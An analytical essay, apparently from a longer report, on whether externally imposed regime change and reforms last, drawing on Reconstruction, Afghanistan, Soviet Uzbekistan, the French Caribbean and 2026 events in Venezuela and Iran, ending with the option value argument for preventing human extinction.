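Foreign powers tend to overthrow weak governments, and weak states are more likely to have civil wars anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in ten poor countries and one in ten rich countries will have a civil war in the next decade, whatever outsiders do. A great power overthrows the governments of eight poor countries and two rich ones. The expected number of civil wars among them is 8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.4. Among two poor and eight rich countries that it leaves alone, the expected number is 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.6. Regime change would seem to more than double the risk of civil war even though it had no effect.

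Matching corrects this error for wealth and other characteristics that researchers can measure, but not for unobserved ones, such as how close an army already was to splitting.

The bias can also inflate the success rate. If the United States mostly acted where it expected to win, its 40 percent success rate is higher than it would have been against a typical hostile government.

Interveners are much worse at predicting what happens after the government falls. Napoleon III believed exiled Mexican conservatives who told him that their country would welcome an Austrian archduke as emperor. The Bush administration listened to the Iraqi exile Ahmed Chalabi. Both ended up fighting insurgencies. Choosing weak states as targets raises the share of governments that fall but probably lowers the share that become democracies, because democracy is harder to build in a weak state.

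Malis and colleagues doubt that the poor record of foreign intervention in general is mostly due to the choice of targets. The few studies with something close to random assignment mostly found failure too. In Vietnam, for example, the US Air Force used computer-generated security scores for hamlets, rounded to a five-point scale. Hamlets just below a cutoff were bombed more than nearly identical ones just above it, and the heavier bombing undermined the American effort to defeat the Viet Cong. This evidence only covers bombing, and nobody has found an equally good natural experiment for regime change.

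### What the interveners wanted

Most of these figures are little help in judging whether outsiders can end an entrenched practice, because interveners rarely had that aim. Downes wrote in 2011 that they often have an interest in installing "pliable dictators" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, 2011). The political scientist James Fearon questioned whether American leaders were really unaware that regime change could lead to civil war and might not bring democracy, according to The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011). If they knew the risks and went ahead, they must have wanted something else enough to accept them.

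Commercial interests may be part of the answer. One study that Malis and colleagues review found that American covert interventions increased American exports to the target country, largely through purchases by its government. Exports grew most in industries where American firms were at a disadvantage, which suggests that the increase came from political influence rather than better products.

Regime change can even undo a reform. Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, redistributed land from large owners, including the American company United Fruit, to peasants. His successors, who took power with American support, reversed the redistribution. American occupiers in Japan had pressed for a similar land reform less than ten years earlier.

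A study that measures success by democracy can also miss a reform that worked. Oman abolished slavery soon after the British-backed coup of 1970 but remained an absolute monarchy, so such a study would count the coup as a failure.

The findings about imposed leaders are more relevant to entrenched practices. A leader who bans something that powerful subjects want to keep will please his patron but anger the people he depends on. If nearly half of imposed leaders are overthrown by force, one who enacts such a ban is probably at greater risk, unless many people in the country already want it.

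### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early January 2026 the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face trial on drug charges. His deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. President Trump said he would cooperate with her in return for access to Venezuelan oil, according to DW. In 2025 Maduro had offered to open the country's oil and gold projects to American companies, so the operation may have gained the United States little that it could not have negotiated.

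The government survived the fall of its leader. In late October, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). In an interview published by mid-November, she said she had never wished to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked about running (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

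Venezuela's earlier experience of democracy is a good sign by Monten and Downes's findings, but the survival of Maduro's political system is a bad one. The opposition also has strong support. Its candidate won more than twice as many votes as Maduro in July 2024, and the government suppressed the result. Leaving the state in place may have reduced the risk of civil war by giving the army less reason to scatter, but it also left power with people who could lose it in a fair election.

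The war on Iran has achieved less. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump initially said that one goal was to remove the regime, but within days his defense secretary said the war was "not a so-called regime change war". In late April, *How the War Saved the Iranian Regime* (2026) reported that the Islamic Republic had not collapsed and seemed to have consolidated around its hard-liners.

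Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. In August, Israeli officials said Mojtaba was badly wounded and had not appeared in public (Perry, 2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*). Former intelligence officials from both countries thought the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, might now be making the main decisions. The system was still in power in mid-November, and The Jerusalem Post's *Between Israel and US elections* said the United States and Israel had been forced to acknowledge its resilience.

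Iran could count as a successful regime change under a literal reading of the datasets' definition, because foreign governments killed its effective leader. Few Iranians would recognize it as one. Mina (2026) cautions in *Survival Is Not Strength* that the regime's survival does not make it stronger or more legitimate, and it could still fall.

The war may also have interrupted internal reform. Protests that began in late December 2025 were among the most serious since the 1979 revolution, and *How the War Saved the Iranian Regime* argues that domestic pressure for change had been building before the bombing. The Islamic Republic had survived earlier waves of protest, so the movement might have failed even without the war. But the bombing gave hard-liners a foreign enemy when their main opponents were other Iranians.

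## Why did Reconstruction in the American South collapse?

Reconstruction was the federal government's attempt, between 1865 and 1877, to make former slaves in the American South full citizens. It combined external coercion with internal demand for reform. For most white Southerners it was coercion, because the Confederate states had fought to leave the Union and accepted its terms only because they lost. But roughly a third of Southerners were Black, including four million freed slaves, and they wanted the reform at least as much as Japan's tenants later wanted land.

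Like the lasting reforms in Japan and West Germany, Reconstruction had local support, enough to win elections in several states. White opponents overcame that support by attacking Black Southerners for voting and holding office.

### Laws, agents and soldiers

President Andrew Johnson, who took office after Lincoln's assassination, let former Confederates set up new state governments. After Republicans swept the congressional elections of 1866, Congress overrode him. The Reconstruction Act of March 1867 put ten states into five military districts, each under a general, and required every state to write a constitution that let Black men vote. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, 258 of the 1,027 delegates who wrote these constitutions were Black men, who made up a majority of the delegates in South Carolina.

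The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made the former slaves citizens and forbade states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. The Fifteenth (1870) barred the states and the federal government from denying a man the vote because of his race, but it did not forbid literacy tests or poll taxes.

The Freedmen's Bureau, an army agency that Congress created in 1865, handed out food, opened schools, settled disputes over labor contracts and helped register voters. At its height it had about 900 agents in the former Confederacy, or one for every 4,400 freed people, according to *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2025). Congress cut most of the bureau's funding from January 1869 and closed it in 1872.

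The Ku Klux Klan, a white secret society founded in 1866, whipped and murdered Black voters and their white allies. In 1870 and 1871 Congress passed the Enforcement Acts, which made it a federal crime to conspire to deprive people of their rights. Congress also created a Department of Justice to bring the cases. President Ulysses Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine South Carolina counties in October 1871, so soldiers could hold suspects without trial. Prosecutors won hundreds of convictions across the South, and by 1872 they had broken the Klan.

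The army behind these laws was small. The historian Gregory Downs used its monthly reports to locate the soldiers and published the results with Scott Nesbit as *Mapping Occupation*. Emerging Civil War's *Echoes of Reconstruction* (2024) uses their data to show that South Carolina had 10,307 federal soldiers in July 1865 and 1,992 in June 1866. Georgia, with about a million people, had 593. The former Confederacy had fewer than 40,000 in 1866, according to *Occupation of the South*. About 20,000 occupied the ten states in 1867, and 11,000 remained at the end of 1869. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* reports that the number of army posts fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 by 1876.

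Near their posts, soldiers removed sheriffs and judges, overruled local laws and tried white offenders in military courts, but they could do little farther away. A Freedmen's Bureau commissioner wrote that the wrongs increased "just in proportion to the distance from the United States authorities".

### What enforcement achieved

More than 1,300 Black men held office in the South between 1866 and 1880, in posts from school board member to governor. *Do Black Politicians Matter?* (Logan 2018) measured their effect on county taxes, which paid for schools and roads. In a simple comparison, counties collected 9 cents more tax per person in 1870 for each additional Black official. But counties that wanted higher taxes may have elected more Black officials.

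Logan therefore used the number of free Black people in each county in 1860. A disproportionate share of the officials came from this group, and since they could not vote before the war, their number should not reflect what local voters thought about taxes. By this method, each official raised taxes by about 20 cents per person, more than a laborer earned in an hour. The estimate is reliable only if counties with more free Black people did not have higher taxes for some other reason, such as more trade.

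The increase did not last. Logan (2020), in *Black Officeholders and Spending on Public Goods*, gives the average revenue per person:

| Counties | 1870 | 1880 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Black officials during Reconstruction | $1.56 | $0.89 | −$0.67 |
| Without | $0.96 | $0.98 | +$0.02 |

Taxes in counties that had elected Black officials fell by 69 cents relative to other counties, more than their original lead of 60 cents. Logan takes this as a sign that the officials, not the voters' preferences, had raised taxes. The figures alone cannot show that, because by 1880 white violence had also driven many of the voters from the polls.

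Some of the benefits outlasted the taxes. Logan found that exposure to Black officials narrowed the literacy gap between Black and white men by about 7 percent. White children also gained from the new schools. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of Black officials raised the number of students in school by an estimated 34 Black students and 125 white students.

In *Inequality and Racial Backlash* (2024), Chyn, Haggag and Stuart compared 341 counties that had a Freedmen's Bureau office with counties in the same state that had been similar in population and transportation in 1860. An office raised Black voter registration by about 14 percentage points. Similar counties without an office averaged 0.6 Black officeholders, and having an office added 1.3. An office also raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 5 points in 1868, but that effect began shrinking in 1872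 and had disappeared by 1892.

Black men's education was harder to take away than their vote. Frieden and colleagues looked at both troops and Freedmen's Bureau offices. In 1880, about 21 percent of Black children attended school in the average county. The share was 2.4 percentage points higher where there had been a Bureau office, and 1.2 points higher for every 100 additional soldiers. In 1900, Black farmers were still more likely to own their land in counties that had had more troops. Frieden and colleagues acknowledge that the army and the Bureau did not choose their locations at random, so some of these differences may have had other causes.

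### How the federal government gave up

In 1872 Congress restored political rights to most former Confederates. A financial panic in September 1873 started a long depression. Many voters blamed the Republicans for it, and in 1874 the Democrats won the House of Representatives. After that, Congress was unlikely to pay for more enforcement.

White paramilitary groups such as the White League in Louisiana and the Red Shirts in Mississippi and South Carolina operated more openly than the Klan had. They were especially active around elections, and a third of the race riots of 1873 took place in the week before a local vote. More than a tenth of Black officials suffered violence during the period. In Mississippi, Charles Caldwell escaped an armed mob in 1875, but white men murdered him a few months later.

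Logan, in *Whitelashing*, found that each extra dollar of county tax per person in 1870 made an attack on a Black politician over 25 percent more likely. Attackers were therefore more likely to strike where Reconstruction was costing property owners more money, rather than choosing their targets by race alone.

By the mid-1870s many Northerners were tired of Reconstruction. When Mississippi's governor, Adelbert Ames, asked for federal troops before the 1875 election, the attorney general passed on President Grant's remark that the public was tired of "annual, autumnal outbreaks" in the South. The troops did not come in time, and the Democrats won the election.

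The courts had also weakened the Enforcement Acts. On Easter Sunday 1873, in Colfax, Louisiana, white gunmen attacked Black men who were defending the courthouse after a disputed election. The gunmen killed at least 60 people and perhaps 150, many of them after they had surrendered. Federal prosecutors charged nearly 100 men but convicted only three. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the Supreme Court threw out even those convictions. It reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private individuals, and that the prosecutors had not alleged a racial motive. Victims of paramilitary violence now depended mostly on state courts, which the attackers' political allies controlled in much of the South.

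The presidential election of 1876 depended on disputed returns from three Southern states. A commission set up by Congress awarded all three to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. Democrats let the count finish after receiving assurances that he would stop protecting the last Republican governments in the South, though historians disagree about how far this amounted to a deal. In April 1877 Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses in South Carolina and Louisiana back to their barracks, and the Republican governments in both states fell.

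When federal troops withdrew from the statehouses of Louisiana and South Carolina in 1877, Democrats had already regained the other nine former Confederate states. In most of the South, Reconstruction collapsed while federal troops were still in the region. The federal government had become unwilling to enforce Reconstruction well before it withdrew them.

### Disfranchisement came later

Many Black men in the South kept voting after Reconstruction ended in 1877. Their turnout fell by more than 20 percent between the late 1860s and the 1880s, but many were still voting in the 1890s. North Carolina had a Black congressman, George Henry White, until 1901.

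Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890 that required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or explain a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. Because the rules did not mention race, they got around the Fifteenth Amendment. Louisiana followed in 1898 with a literacy or property test, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, nearly all of them white. Chyn and colleagues report that the number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from 130,344 in 1896 to 5,320 in 1900. By 1904 it was about 1,300.

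Southern Democrats may have delayed partly because they feared provoking Congress. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections. The Senate dropped it the next year, and in 1894 Congress repealed much of the existing enforcement law. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules. Until then, the unused federal power to supervise elections may have restrained the South much as Palmerston thought the Aberdeen Act restrained Brazil.

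Politics within the South also changed. As long as Democrats could win elections through fraud and intimidation, they had less need to rewrite state constitutions. In the 1890s the Populists, a party of indebted farmers, sought Black votes in several states, which gave Democrats a new reason to disenfranchise Black voters altogether. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be true.

### Too little force or no land?

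Many historians think the federal government used too little force for too short a time. The strongest evidence is that force worked when the government used it. Prosecutors and soldiers broke the Klan in about two years. Chacón and Jensen found that places under occupation in the Deep South between 1866 and 1871 were around 11 percent less likely to report murders of Black people the following year, as cited in *Black Troops, White Rage, and Political Violence in the Postbellum American South* (Byun and Kwon, 2025). The study Broadstreet describes used the closing of army posts and found that the presence of troops helped Black candidates win seats in state legislatures.

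But a temporary occupation also left resentment. Byun and Kwon found 34 percent more lynchings between 1880 and 1909 in Deep South counties where Black soldiers had been stationed nearby. Former slaveholders found it especially humiliating to take orders from Black soldiers. White troops had no clear effect on later lynchings. This partly conflicts with *US history shows that progress towards racial equity has been met with violence*, in which Stewart and Kitchens link Union troops in general to both higher Black literacy and more lynchings.

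Chyn and colleagues also found a backlash around Bureau offices. Counties with an office had 22 percent more lynchings between 1882 and 1900 than similar counties without one, and attacks on Black schools were more than three times as common. Officials were better placed to record violence near their own offices, so better reporting could explain some of the difference in the early years. It is less likely to explain the lynchings, which took place long after the Bureau had closed.

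Byun and Kwon conclude that the government relaxed its use of force too soon. Their results are consistent with this but do not test it, because no part of the South had a long occupation to compare with the short ones. Resentment might have faded under another twenty years of federal protection, or it might have lasted as long as the troops stayed.

The other explanation is that Reconstruction gave Black Southerners votes but no land. In January 1865 General William Sherman set aside coastal land for freed families in plots of up to 40 acres. About 40,000 people settled there, but later that year President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land to its former owners. Most freed people ended up working for planters, often as sharecroppers who gave up part of the harvest as rent, and a man could be evicted for voting against the planter's wishes.

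Black politicians tried to use taxes to make large landowners sell land they were not farming, but this failed. Logan found that counties with higher taxes in 1870 had fewer farms in 1880, whereas breaking up estates would have produced more. Tenants gained somewhat better terms, perhaps because owners put more land into use and needed people to work it.

Frieden and colleagues find some support for the land explanation. Federal troops and Bureau offices brought smaller benefits in areas suited to cotton, where planters had the most control over their workers. Black farm ownership was also lower there in 1900. The study controls for the size of the Black population, so the pattern probably isn't just a result of white voters feeling more outnumbered. The pattern suggests that planters' power weakened the reform, but it cannot show that giving away their land would have saved it.

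Land alone would probably not have saved Reconstruction. About a quarter of the South's Black farmers owned land by 1900, without any redistribution, and Southern states disfranchised them along with other Black Southerners. Japan's new landowners could defend their farms by voting because they could go to the polls without being attacked. Black landowners would have been a minority in most Southern states and would have needed protection to keep their farms. One army lieutenant in Florida expected planters to do everything they could to keep freed people from getting land, but to avoid open violence while soldiers were in the state.

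The lack of sustained force therefore better explains the collapse. Land reform might have reduced the force needed, since a family with its own farm could at least vote without risking eviction. But either policy depended on Northern voters, who had to keep paying for it and gained little, and by 1874 they were electing politicians who would not fund it.

### The return of federal enforcement

Federal enforcement returned in 1965 because Black Southerners and their allies campaigned for it. After Alabama police beat marchers in Selma that March, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended literacy tests in most of the Deep South and sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7 percent to 60 percent in roughly two years.

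The act also required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing their voting rules. Prosecutors using the Enforcement Acts had to prove a crime after the election was over, whereas preclearance blocked a new rule until the state had shown that the rule did not discriminate. Preclearance cost less than an army and was much harder to evade. In 1973 Barbara Jordan of Texas and Andrew Young of Georgia became the first Black members of Congress from the South since White (Russell, 2026, *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*).

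In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed approval because it relied on decades-old data. Congress has not replaced the formula, so preclearance has effectively ended. That left Section 2 of the act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide but normally takes a lawsuit to enforce.

The court narrowed Section 2 on 29 April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, but its 2022 map gave them a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After Black voters sued, the state drew a second majority-Black district. The court ruled 6–3 that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because Section 2 had not required the extra district. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that the decision overhauled a legal test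 courts had used for four decades, and that challenges to district maps will now be significantly harder to win.

Opinions differ on how much of Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act is left. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) says the ruling "all but guts" the act, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) says the court stopped short of gutting the section. Section 2 remains law, but a right that people can enforce only by suing protects them much less when they will usually lose.

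In October, Downs told Russell that the South would very likely lose a significant number of Black members of Congress. After the November midterms, an election law scholar said the results may have softened the ruling's immediate effect but not its long-term consequences (Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). Black Power War Room, a partisan campaign site, lists Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Byron Donalds of Florida among six Black governors-elect.

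Black Southerners are in a far stronger position than they were after *Cruikshank*. *Callais* affects how states draw districts, not who may vote, and no armed groups are keeping people from the polls. But one election is weak evidence that their representation is safe without federal enforcement, because the harm may take years to appear. Louisiana still had more than 130,000 registered Black voters nineteen years after federal soldiers left its statehouse.

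## Which imposed reforms are reversed when the enforcer leaves?

In the American South, white Democrats took more than a decade after Reconstruction ended in 1877 to change the state constitutions to disenfranchise Black voters. In Afghanistan, the Taliban barred girls from secondary school within months of the American withdrawal in August 2021. Other imposed reforms have outlived the power that enforced them. Central Asian women did not return to the old face veil when the Soviet Union broke up. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, freed slaves stayed free even though Napoleon sent an army against them.

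### Schools for Afghan girls

*Support for Gender Equality* (2021), a report by SIGAR, the American government's watchdog for reconstruction spending at the time, acknowledges that the United States did not invade Afghanistan to advance women's rights. But foreign troops kept the Taliban out of power for twenty years, and foreign donors paid for about half of the education budget. The coercion targeted the people who would have closed the schools rather than parents.

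*Keep education going in Afghanistan* (Giannini, 2021) gives UNESCO's figures for the years after 2001. More recent figures are in ABC News' *2.4 million Afghan girls shut out of secondary school* (2026), Ariana News' *UNESCO warns Afghanistan risks losing an entire generation of professionals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Women's share of Afghan labour market shrinks to 5% under Taliban* (2026).

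| | 2001 | Before the Taliban returned | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls in primary school | Almost none | 2.5 million (2018) | Still legal |
| Girls in secondary school | Very few | Nearly 1 million (2021) | Banned |
| Women in higher education | About 5,000 | About 90,000 | None enrolled at universities |
| Women in the labor force | No figure | 16.5 percent (2020) | 5.1 percent |

The enrollment figures are too high. The education ministry kept absent pupils on its rolls for up to three years, and in 2017 it admitted that about 2 million of its 9.2 million students were permanently absent. American officials often said that 3.5 million girls were in school. If girls were absent at the same rate as students overall, about 2.7 million were attending.

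Most of the gains were in the cities. In 2013–14, 24 percent of urban girls and 59 percent of rural girls of primary age were out of school. In Kandahar, Helmand and three other provinces, more than 85 percent of girls aged 7 to 17 were still out of school in 2017. Many families would not let an older girl be taught by a man, and women made up 67 percent of teachers in Kabul but only 1 percent in rural Zabul.

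Not all rural families opposed schooling, though. SIGAR describes a randomized trial in which only some villages got a small local school. In those villages, the enrollment gap between boys and girls almost disappeared, and the gap in test scores shrank by more than a third. Distance and danger had evidently been keeping many girls at home. But the program had looked for villages that already showed an interest in education, so the trial provides little evidence about the most hostile ones.

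Surveys suggest that most Afghans supported the reform. The Asia Foundation's *2019 Afghan Survey Infographics* (2019) reports that 87 percent supported women's education and 76 percent supported women working outside the home. Support for women's work was lower in 2013, when 51 percent of men and 82 percent of women approved, and the share of all Afghans who were opposed had grown from 27 percent in 2006 to 36 percent (Pew Research Center, 2014). These surveys probably overstate support because interviewers could not work freely in areas the Taliban held.

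### What the Taliban reversed

After closing secondary schools to girls, the Taliban closed universities to women in December 2022. By August 2026 they had issued more than 100 decrees restricting women's rights, according to a UN Women official (Arab News, *Afghan women face grim future as aid cuts compound Taliban repression*, 2026). UN experts warned that a decree on the separation of spouses would permit child marriage and trap women in abusive marriages (IANS, *Taliban decree erodes rights of women and girls*, 2026). Half of Afghan women now leave home only once or twice a month (Daily Maverick, *Half of Afghan women rarely leave home as Taliban restrictions deepen*, 2026).

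UNESCO estimates that the ban shuts 2.4 million girls out of secondary school, but fewer than 1 million girls were in secondary school in 2021, so many of the 2.4 million would probably have been out of school under the old government too. The ban took away their chance of ever going, and it shuts out about a quarter of a million more girls each year, according to Massoud (2026), in *Taliban school ban leaves nearly 3.8 million Afghan girls out of education*.

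Primary school enrolment also fell, from 6.8 million pupils in 2019 to 5.7 million in 2022, partly because the Taliban stopped women from teaching boys (UN Geneva, 2024). By November 2026, 53 percent of primary-age children were out of school (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan Education Crisis*). Teaching was already poor before the Taliban returned. In 2021 Giannini reported that 93 percent of children in late primary school could not read proficiently.

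Demand for girls' schooling in Afghanistan has continued despite the Taliban's ban. Arab News' *Torment of Afghan fathers as daughters deprived of education* (2026) reports that even deeply religious fathers question the ban. *Beyond the Ban* (2026), from the Afghanistan Analysts Network, describes girls studying online and in secret classes, though tighter enforcement has forced some of the secret schools to close. Nobody knows how many girls are still learning this way. The Taliban do not need parents' votes, and they have resisted appeals from the UN and several Islamic countries.

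### Unveiling in Soviet Central Asia

In the 1920s most Muslim women in the towns of Uzbekistan wore a *paranji*, a long robe that covered the head and body, with a horsehair veil over the face. The Communist Party saw the veil as part of the old order and wanted women's labor and political support. On 8 March 1927 it began a campaign called the *hujum*, or "assault". Women burned their veils at rallies, and party officials counted tens of thousands of unveilings that spring.

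Most of these women soon veiled again. Men insulted and attacked them in the street, and the party could not protect them. Relatives and neighbors killed many who had unveiled, up to about 2,000 women in Uzbekistan between 1927 and 1929 by some estimates. The government made these murders a political crime that could carry the death penalty, but it decided against a general ban on the veil. By 1930 it was concentrating on forcing peasants into collective farms, and the party had closed its women's department.

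Douglas Northrop's *Veiled Empire* (2004) treats the hujum as close to a colonial project. Northrop argues that Moscow's attack on the veil made it a symbol of Muslim and national loyalty, so that some women wore it because the party opposed it, which would be backlash in the strict sense. Marianne Kamp's *The New Woman in Uzbekistan* (2006), which draws on interviews with elderly Uzbek women, gives local people a much larger role. Muslim reformers known as Jadids had promoted girls' schooling before the revolution, and some Uzbek women had unveiled before 1927. Kamp thinks those who killed unveiled women were defending men's control over women more than resisting Russian rule.

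The party chose the date and set the targets, so the campaign was external coercion even though some Uzbeks wanted it. Kamp's evidence is more useful for explaining what happened after the rallies stopped, when the local women who had become teachers and activists were still there.

Over the next thirty years, girls went to Soviet schools, and women took jobs in textile mills, on farms and in offices, especially during the Second World War. In 1926, fewer than one in ten women in Uzbekistan could read, but by 1959 Soviet censuses recorded nearly all women under 50 as literate. By the 1960s, few women wore the paranji.

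Face veiling did not come back in Uzbekistan after 1991. Many women wore headscarves, and some took up newer styles of Islamic dress, but almost all girls continued to go to school. However, former Communist officials ran the independent country and restricted religious dress in 1998, and the government banned most face coverings in public in 2023. The case therefore does not clearly show whether the reform could last without an enforcer, because we don't know how many women would have covered their faces if the law had let them.

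The Soviet Union also backed a communist government in Afghanistan, which forced rural women into literacy classes in the 1980s. Villagers resisted, sometimes violently, and the government retreated to the cities. Soviet troops left in 1989, and the rebels who took power in 1992 called for girls' schools to be closed. Moscow had ruled neighboring Uzbekistan for generations and controlled its villages, but its troops stayed in Afghanistan for less than ten years and never controlled the countryside.

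### Slavery in Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue

In the French Caribbean, the enforcing government changed its policy. Slaves in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, revolted in August 1791. Two years later, French commissioners who needed soldiers against Britain and Spain declared the slaves free. On 4 February 1794 the revolutionary parliament in Paris abolished slavery in every French colony. In Saint-Domingue this confirmed what the rebels had largely won themselves. A French expedition brought abolition to Guadeloupe, where its leader, Victor Hugues, armed freed men to help drive out the British. Planters on France's Indian Ocean islands refused to obey the decree.

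Freedom was limited in both colonies, since the authorities made most former slaves keep working on the plantations. But nobody could legally sell them.

By 1802 Napoleon was at peace with Britain, so his ships could cross the Atlantic safely, and he wanted the sugar colonies to be profitable again. General Antoine Richepance landed in Guadeloupe in May with about 3,500 men. The island's Black and mixed-race soldiers were divided. Their senior officer, Magloire Pélage, cooperated with Richepance, while Louis Delgrès led a revolt. After less than three weeks of fighting, Delgrès and several hundred followers blew themselves up rather than surrender. The French killed or deported thousands of others and in July restored slavery, which lasted until 1848.

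The larger expedition to Saint-Domingue began in much the same way. General Charles Leclerc arrived in February with about 20,000 men, and many more followed. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who governed the colony, surrendered in May, and leading Black generals such as Jean-Jacques Dessalines joined the French. Then Leclerc tried to take the plantation workers' guns, and news arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Revolt spread through the countryside, and in October the generals changed sides. Yellow fever killed Leclerc and most of his army. Britain went back to war with France in 1803 and blockaded the ports. The last large French force surrendered that November.

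Soldiers in both colonies had weapons, so weapons alone do not explain the different outcomes. Saint-Domingue had about half a million freed people, at least five times as many as Guadeloupe, and far more of them had fought in a war. Dessalines could also see what had happened to the soldiers who trusted Richepance, whereas Pélage had to choose a side before the French had openly restored slavery. Without the fever, France might still have won, at least for a time.

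### Four possible conditions for survival

These cases suggest four things that might protect a reform.

| Case | Could beneficiaries defend it? | Did local officials depend on it? | Did a generation grow up under it? | Had those who gained from the old practice lost power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | No | Many did | Yes, mainly in cities | Only until 2021 | Reversed |
| Soviet Central Asia | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes | Largely | Survived |
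| Guadeloupe | Not for long | Some did | No | Only until 1802 | Reversed |
| Saint-Domingue | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Survived |

Four cases cannot prove that four conditions matter, because by Fearon's formula they leave 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom. But one case is enough to show that a condition does not guarantee a reform's survival, or that a reform can survive without it.

A reform can be reversed after a generation has grown up under it, and it can survive without one. About two-thirds of Afghans were under 25 in 2021 (Akseer et al., *Afghanistan in 2021*, 2021) and had grown up with girls' schools at least legal. Freedom survived in Saint-Domingue although it had lasted only about nine years when Leclerc landed. Growing up with a reform makes people less likely to want it reversed. This probably helped in Uzbekistan, where few women under 50 had ever worn the paranji, but it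 does not stop an armed group that can rule without people's consent.

The explanation that reforms last when their beneficiaries can defend them fits the other three cases best, and it fits the American South, where white paramilitaries outgunned Black voters. Central Asia offers little evidence either way, because nobody with an army tried to bring the paranji back. The closest test was Tajikistan's civil war of 1992–97, in which politicians from the Soviet establishment defeated an opposition that included an Islamist party, but that party was not fighting to restore the veil.

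Officials who depend on a reform can protect it only if they stay in office. By 2019 women held a quarter of Afghanistan's civil service jobs, and many of them owed their careers to the changes since 2001, but they could not protect those changes once the Taliban controlled the ministries. In Uzbekistan, officials who had risen under Soviet rule took over the state when that rule ended. In Hanover, by contrast, the old dynasty returned and undid the French reforms. Officials also have to believe that a reversal would hurt them personally. Saint-Domingue's generals served France while they expected to keep their rank and freedom, and turned against it when they stopped expecting to.

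Driving out the people who gained from the old practice is less effective if they can return. Planters who had fled Guadeloupe came back under French protection, and Taliban leaders rebuilt their movement in Pakistan. The Soviet state, by contrast, confiscated landowners' property and imprisoned or killed much of the Muslim clergy, which left few people able to organize a return to the old customs. In Haiti, Dessalines had most of the remaining French colonists killed in 1804, but he had already won the war, so the killings cannot explain why slavery did not return.

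This last condition is also easier to meet for slavery than for the seclusion of women. A government can expel a few thousand planters, but the men who gain from keeping women at home are husbands and fathers in millions of households. These men have to change their minds, as many Afghan fathers seem to have done.

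## Could a world without outside powers still correct itself?

Afghan girls whom the Taliban shut out of school can still study online, and some families have moved abroad. If a single world government closed girls' schools, families would have no other country to move to. The option value argument for preventing human extinction must hold in that kind of world too.

### The option value argument

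The argument has four steps.

1. If humanity dies out, nobody can undo it.
2. If humanity survives, later generations will probably know more than people today about what is valuable and what their choices will lead to.
3. They will also be able and willing to correct grave errors, including those in the society they inherit.
4. Preventing extinction is therefore worth a great deal, even to somebody who doubts that the future will be good.

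The history of slavery, sati and apartheid is relevant to step 3 of the argument, as is the main objection to the argument. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider whether humanity should settle space, a decision that people today could leave to their descendants. To call it off for moral reasons, the descendants would need good values, a willingness to give up the profits, and enough coordination to stop anyone from settling space alone. But descendants who met these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly decent way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not call it off.

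Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 futures are equally likely and 40 are bad. In 10 of those, decent people have made a mistake that does 1 unit of harm per future. In the other 30, cruel rulers do 10 units of harm per future. If the decent people correct their mistakes, they remove 10 of the 310 units, or about 3 percent. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the value of the future has a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, and the option is worth 0.07.

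*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum essay, argues more bluntly that a world whose people could reflect carefully and act together would hardly be a dystopia. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because later people will know more. One reader doubted that reflection would help much, since many people might think hard and still want to punish outsiders or wrongdoers severely.

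These writers mostly assume that the people in charge have to make the correction. In the historical cases, rulers often acted only under pressure. Petitioners and a slave revolt moved a reluctant British Parliament, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves. A badly run world could still improve if its victims and critics kept some way to put pressure on its rulers. The option value argument therefore requires rulers whom others can pressure, even if those rulers are not wise or kind.

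### Why a single world order is the hard case

Outside pressure requires at least two powers. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. Khamis, the boy who dived off a slave ship near Muscat, could swim to a British warship. East Germans could see on West German television how people lived under another system. Foreign banks could refuse to lend to South Africa because its government had no power over them. Under a world state, there would be no rival army, no foreign example and nobody to impose sanctions. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasizes that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

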